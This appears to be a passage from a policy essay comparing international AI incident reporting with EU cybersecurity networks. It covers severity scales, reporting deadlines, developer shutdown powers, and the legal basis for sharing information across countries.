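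AI also has no common severity scale. Cybersecurity doesn't have one yet either, but its networks have met and exchanged warnings for years without it. The lack of a scale matters most when officials must decide whether to escalate, and that decision is harder for AI because some of the worst cases start with no visible harm. A scale based only on the number of victims would rate a stolen model at zero. A scale for AI would also have to consider what the model can do, whether anyone still controls it and whether the developer can reverse the damage.

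AI agents can act faster than 27 governments can arrange a meeting, so no network of officials could have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. Nor could one have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file in time. In the first minutes, the response has to come from automatic limits and the developer's power to switch a model off. Officials are useful in the days afterwards, and the cyber reporting deadlines suit that work better than those for AI. A report after 24 hours could still have warned other countries about the heart medicine, while one after ten days would have come too late for most patients.

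The hardest difference to overcome is that a worldwide scheme would lack the shared legal order behind the EU's networks, with its binding duties, court and common budget. The EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed, but the United States opposes international regulation, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). That opposition matters because most of the companies whose reports such a body would need are American.

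Law is less essential to sharing information. Governments set up EU-CyCLONe two years before it had a legal basis, and response teams around the world follow the Traffic Light Protocol without a treaty. The legal duty in NIS2 also didn't make Belgium notify anyone about the airport attack. The EU can reach foreign developers through its own market, because any company that wants to sell there must answer the AI Office, wherever it is based. This lets the EU get information from companies in California, but doesn't give it the right to pass that information to crisis managers in Tokyo or Nairobi, or any assurance that they would share what they know in return.
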